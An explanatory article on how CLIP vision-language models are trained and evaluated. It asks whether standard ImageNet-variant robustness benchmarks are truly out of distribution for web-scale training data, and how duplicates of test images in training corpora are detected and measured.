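# Testing CLIP models out of distribution: how to build a test set that is distant from the training data

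## How CLIP is trained and tested, and why its robustness scores came into question

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training computer-vision models on images from the web and the text published with them. OpenAI introduced it in 2021, and the name now covers models from many groups. Each CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which are neural networks that turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. The trained model can then sort images into categories without labelled examples of those categories.

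CLIP drew attention largely because it seemed robust. Earlier image classifiers lost much of their accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, where the images differ from the training images, while CLIP models lost far less. But those tests may not have been out of distribution for CLIP, because the people who built them had a much smaller training set in mind than the hundreds of millions of web images or more that a CLIP model learns from.

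### Contrastive training and zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They first trained networks to predict the words of each image's caption, but progress was slow because the text around web images varies so much. They then switched to the easier task of matching the images in a batch to their captions. This made learning about four times as efficient, as measured by accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that had long been the field's standard benchmark.

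One training step goes like this. Take N image-caption pairs (OpenAI used 32,768). The encoders turn image i into a vector Iᵢ and caption j into a vector Tⱼ, both scaled to length one, so that the product Iᵢ·Tⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The result is an N × N grid of similarities, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and N² − N false pairs everywhere else. A learned scale factor s multiplies the whole grid, and the loss for pair i is

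Lᵢ = −½ [ log( exp(s Iᵢ·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s Iᵢ·Tⱼ) ) + log( exp(s Iᵢ·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s Iⱼ·Tᵢ) ) ]

The first term is small when image i matches its own caption much better than any other caption in the batch. The second is small when caption i matches its own image much better than any other image in the batch. Training uses no class labels and adjusts both encoders to lower the average loss. This moves the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of false pairs further apart, which is why the loss is called "contrastive".

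Classification uses the same comparison. Suppose the image is a photograph of a banana and there are three classes. The user puts each class name into a short caption, the text encoder embeds the captions, and the model compares each caption embedding with the image embedding. Suppose the cosines are 0.27 for "a photo of a banana", 0.25 for "a photo of a lemon" and 0.12 for "a photo of a canoe" (invented numbers). Multiplying them by a scale factor of 100, the highest that OpenAI allowed, gives scores of 27, 25 and 12. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of all three gives probabilities of 88% for banana, 12% for lemon and almost zero for canoe, so the model picks banana.

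Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images that a CLIP model labels correctly in this way. "Zero-shot" means only that nobody tuned the model on the benchmark's own labelled images; the training data may well include thousands of captioned pictures of bananas. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million of ImageNet's labelled examples. That score includes 1.3 points from using the template "a photo of a" instead of bare class names, and another 3.5 from averaging 80 templates.

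### The training corpora

OpenAI built CLIP's training set by searching public web sources for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. It kept up to 20,000 pairs per query, for a total of 400 million. OpenAI has not released this dataset, and according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most replications use open datasets from the community group LAION.

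*LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) collected images from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, along with their alt-text, the description a web page supplies in case an image fails to load. It then used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.3. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) scaled nearly the same method up to 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text.

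Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl so that researchers could compare ways of filtering them. They first removed near-duplicates of their test images. A model trained on their best subset, DataComp-1B, which has 1.4 billion pairs, scored 79.2% on ImageNet, against 75.5% for an OpenAI model with the same architecture and training compute.

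### The test sets

Most robustness tests for CLIP start from ImageNet's training photographs. They keep some or all of ImageNet's classes but change something about the images.

ImageNet-V2 differs the least from ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could with new photographs. The shift therefore comes from small differences in how crowd workers selected images.

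Two test sets change the style of the images. For ImageNet-Sketch, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus each class name, limited the results to black and white, and cleaned them by hand. The set has 50,000 images, 50 per class, including flipped and rotated copies for classes with too few sketches. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and tattoos. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected it mostly from Flickr and added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two sets partly overlap. They reasoned that renditions should be new to a model trained on ImageNet, because ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs.

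ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because they are hard to classify. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded images from iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo and other sites, then removed every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained, and the team selected 80 of those by hand. The full set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, and the team estimated human accuracy on it at about 90%.

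*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes two more test sets. ObjectNet consists of crowd-sourced images of objects with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and simulated weather, to ImageNet's validation images.

DomainNet, by contrast, comes from research on transferring a classifier from one image style to another. It contains images of 345 object classes in six domains (photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick doodles), and its own photographs usually serve as the baseline.

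### Effective robustness

A raw score on one of these sets is hard to interpret, because models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on the shifted sets too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model with 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another with 90% and 76%. The second model has the higher shifted score, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

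Their remedy was to ask how far a model's shifted accuracy exceeds what its standard accuracy would predict. They took 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness technique, plotted shifted against standard accuracy, and fitted a baseline β through the points. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. An ordinary model sits on the baseline and has ρ = 0.

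OpenAI's best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNet-V2. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that ImageNet-trained models typically lose about 12 points between the two. An ImageNet-trained model that scored 76.2% on ImageNet would therefore be expected to score roughly 64.2% on ImageNet-V2, so CLIP's effective robustness is ρ ≈ 70.1 − 64.2 = 5.9 points. This is approximate because it uses a flat 12-point drop instead of the fitted curve.

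A gain of six points was large compared with earlier results. Taori and colleagues had tested 204 models and found that most techniques for improving robustness did not help with shifts between natural images. The accurate models that rose above the baseline had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and the examples they list gained between 1.1 and 2.1 points. Extra data did not always help, since one model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the baseline.

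Radford and colleagues' scores show where CLIP gained. The middle column gives the scores for CLIP's image encoder with a classifier fitted on top of it using ImageNet's labelled training images. Noisy Student was among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers of the time.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP fitted to ImageNet | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
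| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | 84.9 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 66.2 | 68.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | 74.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | 47.6 |

The table allows a fair comparison between models but not between test sets, because ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet use only some of ImageNet's classes. Zero-shot CLIP scores 12 points lower than Noisy Student on ImageNet and 14 points higher on ImageNet-R. Fitting CLIP to ImageNet raised its score on ImageNet itself by 9.2 points but lowered it on four of the five shifted sets. Radford and colleagues did not claim to know why zero-shot CLIP did so well on the shifted sets, but they listed the large and varied training data and the use of language as possible reasons.

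### What made CLIP robust

Fang and colleagues tried to separate five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution (which images it contains), language supervision during training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had already addressed size by showing that training on a random subset of the same data lowers a model's accuracy but does not change its effective robustness.

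"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of language supervision by holding the training images fixed. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. They trained one model on the images with captions, as CLIP does, and another with the same image encoder on the same images with class labels. Both fell on roughly the same trend line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the captioned model from OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million pairs, raised accuracy but still gave no effective robustness.

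The second experiment instead kept web images and removed nearly all the language. It used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces robust models. Fang and colleagues took an image encoder trained only on the pictures, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average of shifted test sets |
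|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Images alone, then class labels | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The classifier's effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Two other possible causes were the prompts and the contrastive training method. More than a hundred variations of the prompts produced no gain beyond that from mixing random guesses into a model's answers, and other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness. This left the training distribution as the remaining possible cause.

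The ImageNet-Captions comparison is convincing because the images stay the same. But these models were trained on at most 15 million images, and the YFCC pair scored under 40% on ImageNet, so applying the conclusion to a model trained on 400 million pairs assumes that the trend lines continue to hold.

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) followed up by varying the data source. They trained CLIP models on six collections of 5 to 15 million pairs each: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (images with alt-text from assorted web pages), Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the rest, while on ImageNet-V2 all six followed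 the same line.

The robustness of a model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Training on all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same trend line as the smaller mixture. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's result to the other's. If variety alone made CLIP robust, mixing the sources should have produced a more robust model.

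So the training data matters, but it could improve robustness in two ways. Varied images may teach a model features that carry over to pictures unlike any in its training set, which is how Fang and colleagues interpret their result. Or web data may contain many pictures like the test pictures. YFCC differs from ImageNet in both its variety and its resemblance to the test pictures, so training on one instead of the other cannot separate the two effects.

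There were early hints of the second explanation. Radford and colleagues thought that CLIP's large gain on ImageNet-R probably reflected "significant amounts of creative content" in its training data. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced that test set, they had pointed out that Instagram images include renditions, which ImageNet excludes. Radford and colleagues also compared a model trained on YFCC with one trained on an equal-sized sample of OpenAI's corpus. The YFCC model was far better at identifying flowers (48.6% against 21.7%) but worse at identifying cars (3.8% against 10.9%). They guessed that the difference came from how many relevant pictures each source contained.

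The test images also come from the same public web as the training corpora. ImageNet-Sketch was collected from Google Images, ImageNet-R mostly from Flickr, and ImageNet-A from Flickr and similar sites. OpenAI's corpus includes a filtered part of the Flickr collection that YFCC was drawn from. Nguyen and colleagues conceded that it is unclear what "in-distribution" means for a model trained on such data. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) pointed out that researchers had designed these benchmarks to be unlike ImageNet, which did not guarantee that they were also unlike LAION-400M.

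Despite this objection, papers still treat variants of ImageNet as distribution shifts for CLIP. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) lists ImageNet as in-distribution and ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (November 2026) uses the same four variants to measure robustness to natural distribution shifts.

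## What "out of distribution" means when the training set is much of the web

The usual definitions of "out of distribution" come from work on models with a fixed list of classes and much smaller training sets. For a model trained on much of the web, some of these definitions fit nearly every test set, and others are impossible to check.

### Why a difference in distribution is too weak

Test data are commonly called out of distribution when they come from a different probability distribution than the training data. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines this as p_test(x) ≠ p_train(x) for some image x, where p_train(x) is the probability that the process behind the training data yields x, and p_test(x) is the same probability for the test data.

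Almost any curated test set meets this condition, because its makers chose classes, sources and image formats, and each choice changes the probabilities. One can check for a difference by training a network to guess which of two collections an image came from. Ye and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and equal numbers of images from each collection, the network's accuracy is at most

½ ∫ max{p_train(x), p_test(x)} dx

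Suppose a network is trained to tell which of two distributions an image came from, with equal numbers of images from each. The best possible accuracy is 50% if the distributions are identical and 100% if no image could come from both. So if the network reliably beats 50% on images it was not trained on, the distributions differ.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, ran this kind of test on six large image collections, three at a time. Their network identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images from YFCC, Conceptual Captions and DataComp, where guessing would give 33.3%. It scored above 62% on all 20 trios. On YFCC, DataComp and LAION it reached 72.1%. A network that recognised every YFCC image but guessed between the other two would get 66.7%, so DataComp and LAION must also differ, even though both come from Common Crawl. By the bare definition, a random sample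 of DataComp is therefore out of distribution for a model trained on LAION.

These differences may have little to do with what the images show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that the collections differ in typical resolution and that resizing leaves traces a network can learn. They gave 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels to three networks trained to tell YFCC, Conceptual Captions and DataComp apart. The networks each assigned between 746 and 831 of these to DataComp, where such small images are common. Grouping real images by content, using embeddings from the vision model DINOv2, recovered the source only 47% of the time. That probably understates the difference in content, since a simple classifier trained on the same embeddings reached 67%. Still, the inequality can hold because of image size alone.

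### Outside the support, or only rare

A stricter definition would count only images outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of images with a probability above zero. It would exclude images in regions of low density, which are improbable but possible.

For a web corpus, the stricter definition is either trivial to meet or impossible to check, depending on what "the training distribution" means. If it means the corpus itself, a fixed set of files, then any image without an exact copy in the corpus is outside the support, including nearly every new photograph. If it means the process that produced the corpus (everything that people might have put online and a crawler might have saved), then the corpus is only a sample, and we can't establish from a sample that an image had zero probability.

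Suppose a certain kind of image has probability p, and the corpus consists of N independent draws. The chance that the corpus contains no such image is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If an image type makes up a fraction p = 1 in a billion of web images, a corpus of N = 400 million has about a 67% chance of containing no examples of it. Finding none in the corpus therefore shows only that p is below about 3/N, or 1 in 133 million, with 95% confidence. The real limit is looser because popular pictures recur on many pages, so web images are not independent draws.

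Statisticians have the same problem when they estimate how many distinct outcomes a distribution has. *INSPECTRE* (2018) attributes this to outcomes with negligible but non-zero probabilities. Later work, such as *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (2024), therefore gives only lower bounds. The newest algorithm, in *Optimal Support Size Testing* (2026), gives a number no larger than the true count. With enough samples, that number is also at least the number of outcomes needed to cover all but a small share ε of the probability. The remaining share could contain any number of further outcomes, and the candidates for OOD images would be among them.

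Defining familiar images as those that lie "between" training images, meaning any weighted average of them, also fails. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in data with more than 100 dimensions, new samples almost surely fall outside the region these averages cover, even when they come from the same source as the training data.

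Low density is the more useful idea, but an image's density depends on how the images are represented, so anyone who calls an image improbable has to specify the representation. Suppose the images' brightness x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If we record y = x² instead, the density of y is 1/(2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.5 at x = 1. The dark images now look common and the bright ones rare, though the images haven't changed. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that this dependence undermines density-based anomaly detection even when the density is known exactly.

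### Changed images and new classes

Researchers also divide distribution shifts by what changes. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, a benchmark for vision-language models, give the standard formal versions, with y for an image's label:

- **Covariate shift:** p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), but p_train(y|x) = p_test(y|x). The images change and the labels keep their meaning.
- **Semantic shift:** the test labels do not occur in training, so p_train(y) = 0 for each of them.

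*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates covariate shift with a vision system deployed at night, where the categories are familiar but the lighting is different, and semantic shift with a system that is shown a bicycle, a category it was not trained on.

The ImageNet variants are covariate shifts relative to ImageNet, since they reuse its classes. CLIP is trained on captions instead of a fixed list of classes, so semantic shift for CLIP depends on whether a concept appears in the training pairs, and how often.

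The phrase has yet another meaning in OOD detection, the task of flagging images that a classifier should refuse to label. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, explain that when researchers use CLIP for this task, "OOD" means outside the list of classes the user supplied. If the list is "cat" and "dog", a photograph of a horse is OOD, even if CLIP was trained on many photographs of horses. A dog drawn in a style absent from the training data is in-distribution, because "dog" is on the list. Common benchmarks use ImageNet's classes as the list and take the OOD images from other datasets, or divide ImageNet's own classes into two groups. Miyai and colleagues describe OOD status here as "completely unrelated" to CLIP's pretraining data, so high scores on these benchmarks are not evidence that CLIP works well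 on images unlike its training data.

### Five ways to be new

For the question of whether CLIP generalizes, it helps to ask separately about five respects in which a test image can differ from the training corpus:

- **Individual image:** does the corpus contain this image or a near-duplicate of it?
- **Style:** does it contain images made in this way, such as sketches or paintings?
- **Concept:** does it contain this object or idea?
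- **Combination:** does it contain these familiar parts together?
- **Distortion:** does it contain images degraded in this way? The benchmark *LAION-C* (2025) tests this respect.

If a style, concept or combination is missing from the corpus, every image that shows it is missing too. But an image can be missing even when its style and concepts are common there. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed from LAION the images most similar to six standard test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) then ran a style classifier on the remaining images and found that at least 6.4% were still renditions. The test images no longer had close matches in the corpus, but their style was still common in it.

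An image's style and concept can also be new independently of each other. A woodcut of a dog may be new only in style to a model trained on other pictures of dogs. An ordinary photograph of a newly discovered beetle shows a new concept in the most familiar style. A heavily distorted copy of a training photograph may be new only in its distortion.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the scheme to five undistorted images, none of which is in the training corpus.

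| Test image | Style | Concept | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photographed yesterday | familiar | familiar | familiar |
| Sketch of a dog, when training held only sketches of cats | familiar | familiar | new |
| Tattoo of a dog in an ordinary photograph | depends on the rule | familiar | depends on the corpus |
| Polar bear on grass | familiar | familiar | rare |
| Species with ten training images | familiar | rare | familiar |

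A common way to make a test set "new" is to collect its images after the model's training data was collected. This rules out copies of training images, but the new images can still resemble them, as a dog photographed yesterday looks much like the dogs of 2020.

In the second case, the style and the concept are both familiar and only their pairing is new. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ask, for example, whether CLIP can recognise sketches of dogs after training on photographs of dogs and cats but sketches only of cats. They trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures and tested them all on the same sketches. Models that had seen several styles but no sketches scored 30.1%. Models that had also seen sketches of other classes scored slightly less, 28.1%, and models that had seen sketches of the tested classes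 scored 44.3%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a model may learn the shortcut that every sketch belongs to one of the classes it has seen sketched. New styles and new pairings therefore need separate tests, since a new style isn't necessarily harder.

For the tattoo, the answer depends on whether "style" describes the whole picture or the dog in it. The skin has the fine texture of a photograph, but the dog is a drawing. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted images by texture and put tattoos with a clearly visible hand or back into a third, ambiguous group. They labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, which is supposed to contain only renditions, and judged 119 ambiguous and 22 natural. A claim about style therefore needs a written rule for classifying mixed images.

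The polar bear comes from CounterAnimal, a test set for CLIP models. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the set as photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones. Ye and colleagues call a change diversity shift when features occur in only one of the two distributions, and correlation shift when features occur in both but go with different labels. The polar bear on grass is an example of correlation shift, because grass and polar bears are both plentiful on the web but the test set changes how often they appear together. Zoo visitors presumably upload plenty of pictures of polar bears on grass, so even the uncommon pairing is not absent from the web. It is also hard to be sure that the background makes these images difficult. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot fully explain the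 accuracy gaps reported for CLIP models on this set.

The species with ten images is within the support. In a corpus of 400 million pairs, its concept frequency is 1 in 40 million. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows an input to count as OOD when its probability under the training distribution falls below a threshold. Under this rule, the species is OOD if the threshold is 1 in 10 million and in-distribution if it is 1 in 100 million, and the data give no reason to prefer either threshold. The count may also be uncertain. If six of the ten captions read only "small brown bird", the model has been trained on ten images of the species but at most four captions that name it.

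### Is the notion ill-defined for open-vocabulary models?

An open-vocabulary model is one that, like CLIP, accepts any text as a label. Lin and colleagues argue that for such models the boundary between in-distribution and OOD data is "ill-defined". Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers have traditionally built OOD test sets from categories that are absent from the training set.
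2. This requires a list of the training categories, with clear limits to each.
3. Vision-language models learn from loosely labelled web data, in which categories are open-ended, run into one another and combine freely, so there is no such list.
4. The training data of most leading models is closed, so nobody can check that a category was absent.
5. Defining OOD by category is therefore unsound in theory and impossible to verify in practice.

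They conclude that one should ask how well a model has learned an object's meaning. They define an image-and-object pair as out of distribution if the object has little to do with the scene's main subject or appears in an unusual form.

The third premise is right, and it means that images cannot all be sorted into two groups by category. But it concerns only one of the five respects. LAION-400M is a fixed set of files, so it either contains a copy of a given test image or it doesn't. The similarity between a test image and its closest match in the corpus is also definite, once someone has chosen how to compute it. Measurement is still possible even where categories blur. There is no sharp line between "corn" and "food", but one can count the captions that contain the word "corn".

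The fourth premise is about knowledge. If the training data is closed, outsiders cannot verify a claim about it, but the claim is still meaningful. OpenAI's corpus either contains a certain photograph or does not, even if outsiders cannot check. Wang and colleagues treat meaning and verifiability separately. They first define an input as OOD relative to a particular stage of training, "in some specified sense". They then classify training distributions by how much of the data is available. A distribution is fully observable if there is a representative sample, partly observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part, and unobservable if there is nothing.

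*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that truly OOD data is hard to define for models trained on enormous corpora. It therefore trains a language model from scratch on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-4, and tests it on stories with typing errors added. Since the training stories should contain essentially no typing errors, we know exactly what is new in the test stories.

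Lin and colleagues also fall back on training corpora when they validate their own benchmark, by measuring its overlap with the training data of open models. Under their replacement definition, a handbag at the edge of a street scene could count as OOD even if the corpus contains thousands of such handbags. The definition may work well for finding images on which models fail, but it conflates distance from the training data with difficulty, and the dispute over CLIP is about whether images farther from that data are harder for the model.

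Whether a test set is out of distribution (OOD) is well defined once we specify the training corpus, the respect in which the test data should differ from it, and how to measure that difference. This definition doesn't give a single, absolute answer. It also leaves concepts somewhat vague, since someone still has to decide whether an "African bush elephant" is a different concept from an "African elephant".

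### A matter of degree

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the elephant example in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They found that benchmarks counted images as OOD because their labels differed slightly from the training labels. They compare the problem to the ancient puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap, and they propose measuring how far images are from the training data.

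They split each image's CLIP embedding into two halves, one meant to capture content and the other style and image quality. The shift of a test image x relative to a reference set D is then its distance to the nearest reference image, computed separately for each half:

shift(x) = min over x′ in D of distance(x, x′)

With ImageNet as the reference set, they divided a larger collection of ImageNet images into eight levels of content shift and eight of style shift. Most OOD detectors did far better at the highest level of content shift than at the lowest, while style shift made little difference. Using a single OOD label had hidden this variation in performance. The method is limited as a way to test CLIP because it uses CLIP's own embedding to measure how near images are to the reference set.

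Whether a test set is out of distribution depends on the training corpus, the respect in which the two are compared, and the measure used, and changing any one of these can reverse the answer. Sketches are almost absent from ImageNet's training photographs but plentiful in LAION. The pruned version of LAION lacks close matches for the images in ImageNet-R but still contains images in their style. YFCC, Conceptual Captions and DataComp are very different when measured with a trained classifier but fairly similar when grouped by content. The claim "ImageNet-Sketch is out of distribution" leaves all three factors unspecified. A more precise claim is "By this classifier, at most 0.1% of the training corpus consists of sketches", which specifies all three as well as the degree.

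## Copies of test images in the training data

A test set fails as an out-of-distribution test if its images are in the training corpus, since a model may then score well by memorizing them. This overlap is called sample contamination. Identical files are easy to find, but people crop, resize and recompress images when they repost them, so anyone searching for copies has to decide how much an image can change and still count as a copy.

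### Kinds of duplicate

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, sorted redundant images into several categories. They wanted to shrink training sets, but the categories also work for comparing a test image with a training image:

- **Exact duplicates** have identical pixels.
- **Perceptual duplicates** look identical to a typical viewer. They include exact duplicates, but also pairs whose pixel values differ slightly, for example because a website recompressed one of them.
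- **Semantic duplicates** come from the same original but look different, because someone changed the margins, the aspect ratio or the colours.
- **Semantically redundant images** come from different originals but carry much the same information, such as photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks.

A test set is contaminated if the training data contains a near-duplicate of a test image, meaning either a perceptual or a semantic duplicate. Semantically redundant training images don't count as copies, although they may make the test easier.

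Abbas and colleagues measured the dissimilarity of two images as ε, 1 minus the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. As ε rose, the pairs changed gradually from perceptual duplicates to semantic duplicates and then to redundant images. One pair that they labelled a semantic duplicate shows the same subject from slightly different angles, which suggests that the images are separate photographs.

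Duplicates are common in web data. In LAION-440M, a filtered part of LAION's English data, 30% of images had a duplicate at ε = 0.00095 and 50% at ε = 0.03. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. Abbas and colleagues deleted 37% of the images without lowering the trained model's ImageNet accuracy. But their method keeps one image from each group of duplicates, so a test image with ten copies in the corpus would still have one.

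### How to find copies

A search for copies turns every image into a short code, finds the training images whose codes are closest to each test image's, and keeps the matches whose similarity is above some cut-off. Ideally, people then check the matches by eye. Search methods differ mainly in how they produce the code.

**File hashes.** A function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string. Identical files give the same string, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. False matches are practically impossible, but saving a copy again as a JPEG changes its hash, so the comparison misses it. LAION's check for duplicates compared only web addresses, so it counted the same file on two websites as two images.

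**Perceptual hashes** summarise what an image looks like. One common version shrinks the image to 9 × 8 grey pixels and records whether each pixel is brighter than the one to its right. Each of the eight rows gives eight comparisons, so the hash has 64 bits. Two images match if only a few bits differ. Resizing and recompression barely change the bits, but cropping, rotating or mirroring the image moves its contents to other pixels, so the hashes no longer match.

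Radford and colleagues first looked for copies with CLIP's own general-purpose embeddings, which produced false matches and missed some real copies. Different footballs, or different flowers of the same species, had almost perfect similarity because people would describe them in the same way. Copies of images with fine textures, such as fur or stripes, could have surprisingly low similarity if two programs had resized them differently.

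**Learned copy detectors.** OpenAI therefore trained a separate network to detect copies. OpenAI made altered versions of about 30 million images from CLIP's training data by cropping, zooming, stretching, resizing, slightly rotating, recompressing and recolouring them. The network used the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP, but learned to match each image to its altered version instead of to a caption. This taught it to ignore these edits but still treat images of two different footballs as different.

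Most recent audits use one of two public detectors: SSCD (self-supervised copy detection) or Yokoo's model, which won Facebook's 2021 Image Similarity Challenge (ISC21). Gadre and colleagues compared the ISC21 winner with a CLIP model on the challenge's images. With both set to a precision of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the pairs they flagged were real copies, the ISC21 winner found 80% of the copies and CLIP found 2%.

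The challenge includes heavy edits, so Gadre and colleagues also tested changes that are common on the web: compression, flips, rotations, stretching and conversion to greyscale. They mixed altered versions of about 140,000 test images with 560,000 images from LAION. The ISC21 winner did better on nearly all of the changes except very strong stretching.

| Method | Edits it tolerates | What defeats it |
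|---|---|---|
| File hash | None | Any change to the file |
| Perceptual hash | Resizing, recompression | Crops, rotations, mirror images, wide borders |
| CLIP embeddings | Many mild edits | Different resizing of fine textures; also confuses similar objects |
| Learned copy detector | Most edits it was trained on | Very strong stretching (ISC21 winner); edits unlike those in training |

Checking the roughly 50,000 images in ImageNet-Sketch against 400 million training images takes about 2 × 10¹³ comparisons. Looking for duplicates within a training set takes far more, about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ for LAION-440M. Abbas and colleagues reduced this to about 4.6 × 10¹² by sorting the embeddings into 50,000 clusters and comparing images only within each cluster. Another method compresses the embeddings and retrieves approximate nearest neighbours. Both methods can miss copies, for example when an image and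 its copy fall in different clusters.

A lower similarity threshold finds more copies but also more images that only look similar. The right threshold depends on the detector, so the 0.604169 that Gadre and colleagues used with the ISC21 winner can't be compared with the 0.8 and 0.95 that recent audits used with SSCD. Radford and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test set after looking at the closest matches. Manual review can remove false matches but can't recover copies that the search missed.

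### OpenAI's overlap analysis

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI left the copies of test images in the training data and measured their effect. Removing them before training would have required knowing every future test set in advance. They split each test set, which they called All, into Overlap (images with a match above the threshold) and Clean (the rest), and measured the zero-shot accuracy of their largest ResNet-based CLIP model on each part. They estimated how much the copies had inflated the score by subtracting accuracy on Clean from accuracy on All.

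"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" reports no overlap between CLIP's training data and nine of the 35 datasets examined. Most of the nine were synthetic or specialised, such as MNIST's handwritten digits, so their images were unlikely to appear online as ordinary pictures. ObjectNet and Hateful Memes contained only data from after OpenAI built the training set. Across all 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%.

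Copies changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets. Two of those changes were statistically significant after a correction for testing many datasets. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on the bird dataset Birdsnap, where 12.1% of images overlapped. Country211, which tests whether a model can identify the country where a photograph was taken, had the highest overlap, at 21.5%, but the copies raised accuracy on it by only 0.2 points. OpenAI had built Country211 from the Flickr collection YFCC, part of which was also in CLIP's training data.

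Radford and colleagues admitted that they couldn't check how many copies their detector had missed among 400 million images. They also admitted that the images in Overlap may differ from those in Clean in ways unrelated to copying. In the video dataset Kinetics-700, many of the supposed copies were black frames between scenes, and accuracy was about 20 points lower on Overlap than on Clean. In CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, many of the matches were false and involved small objects such as birds and planes. Subtler differences of this kind could hide a real benefit from copies.

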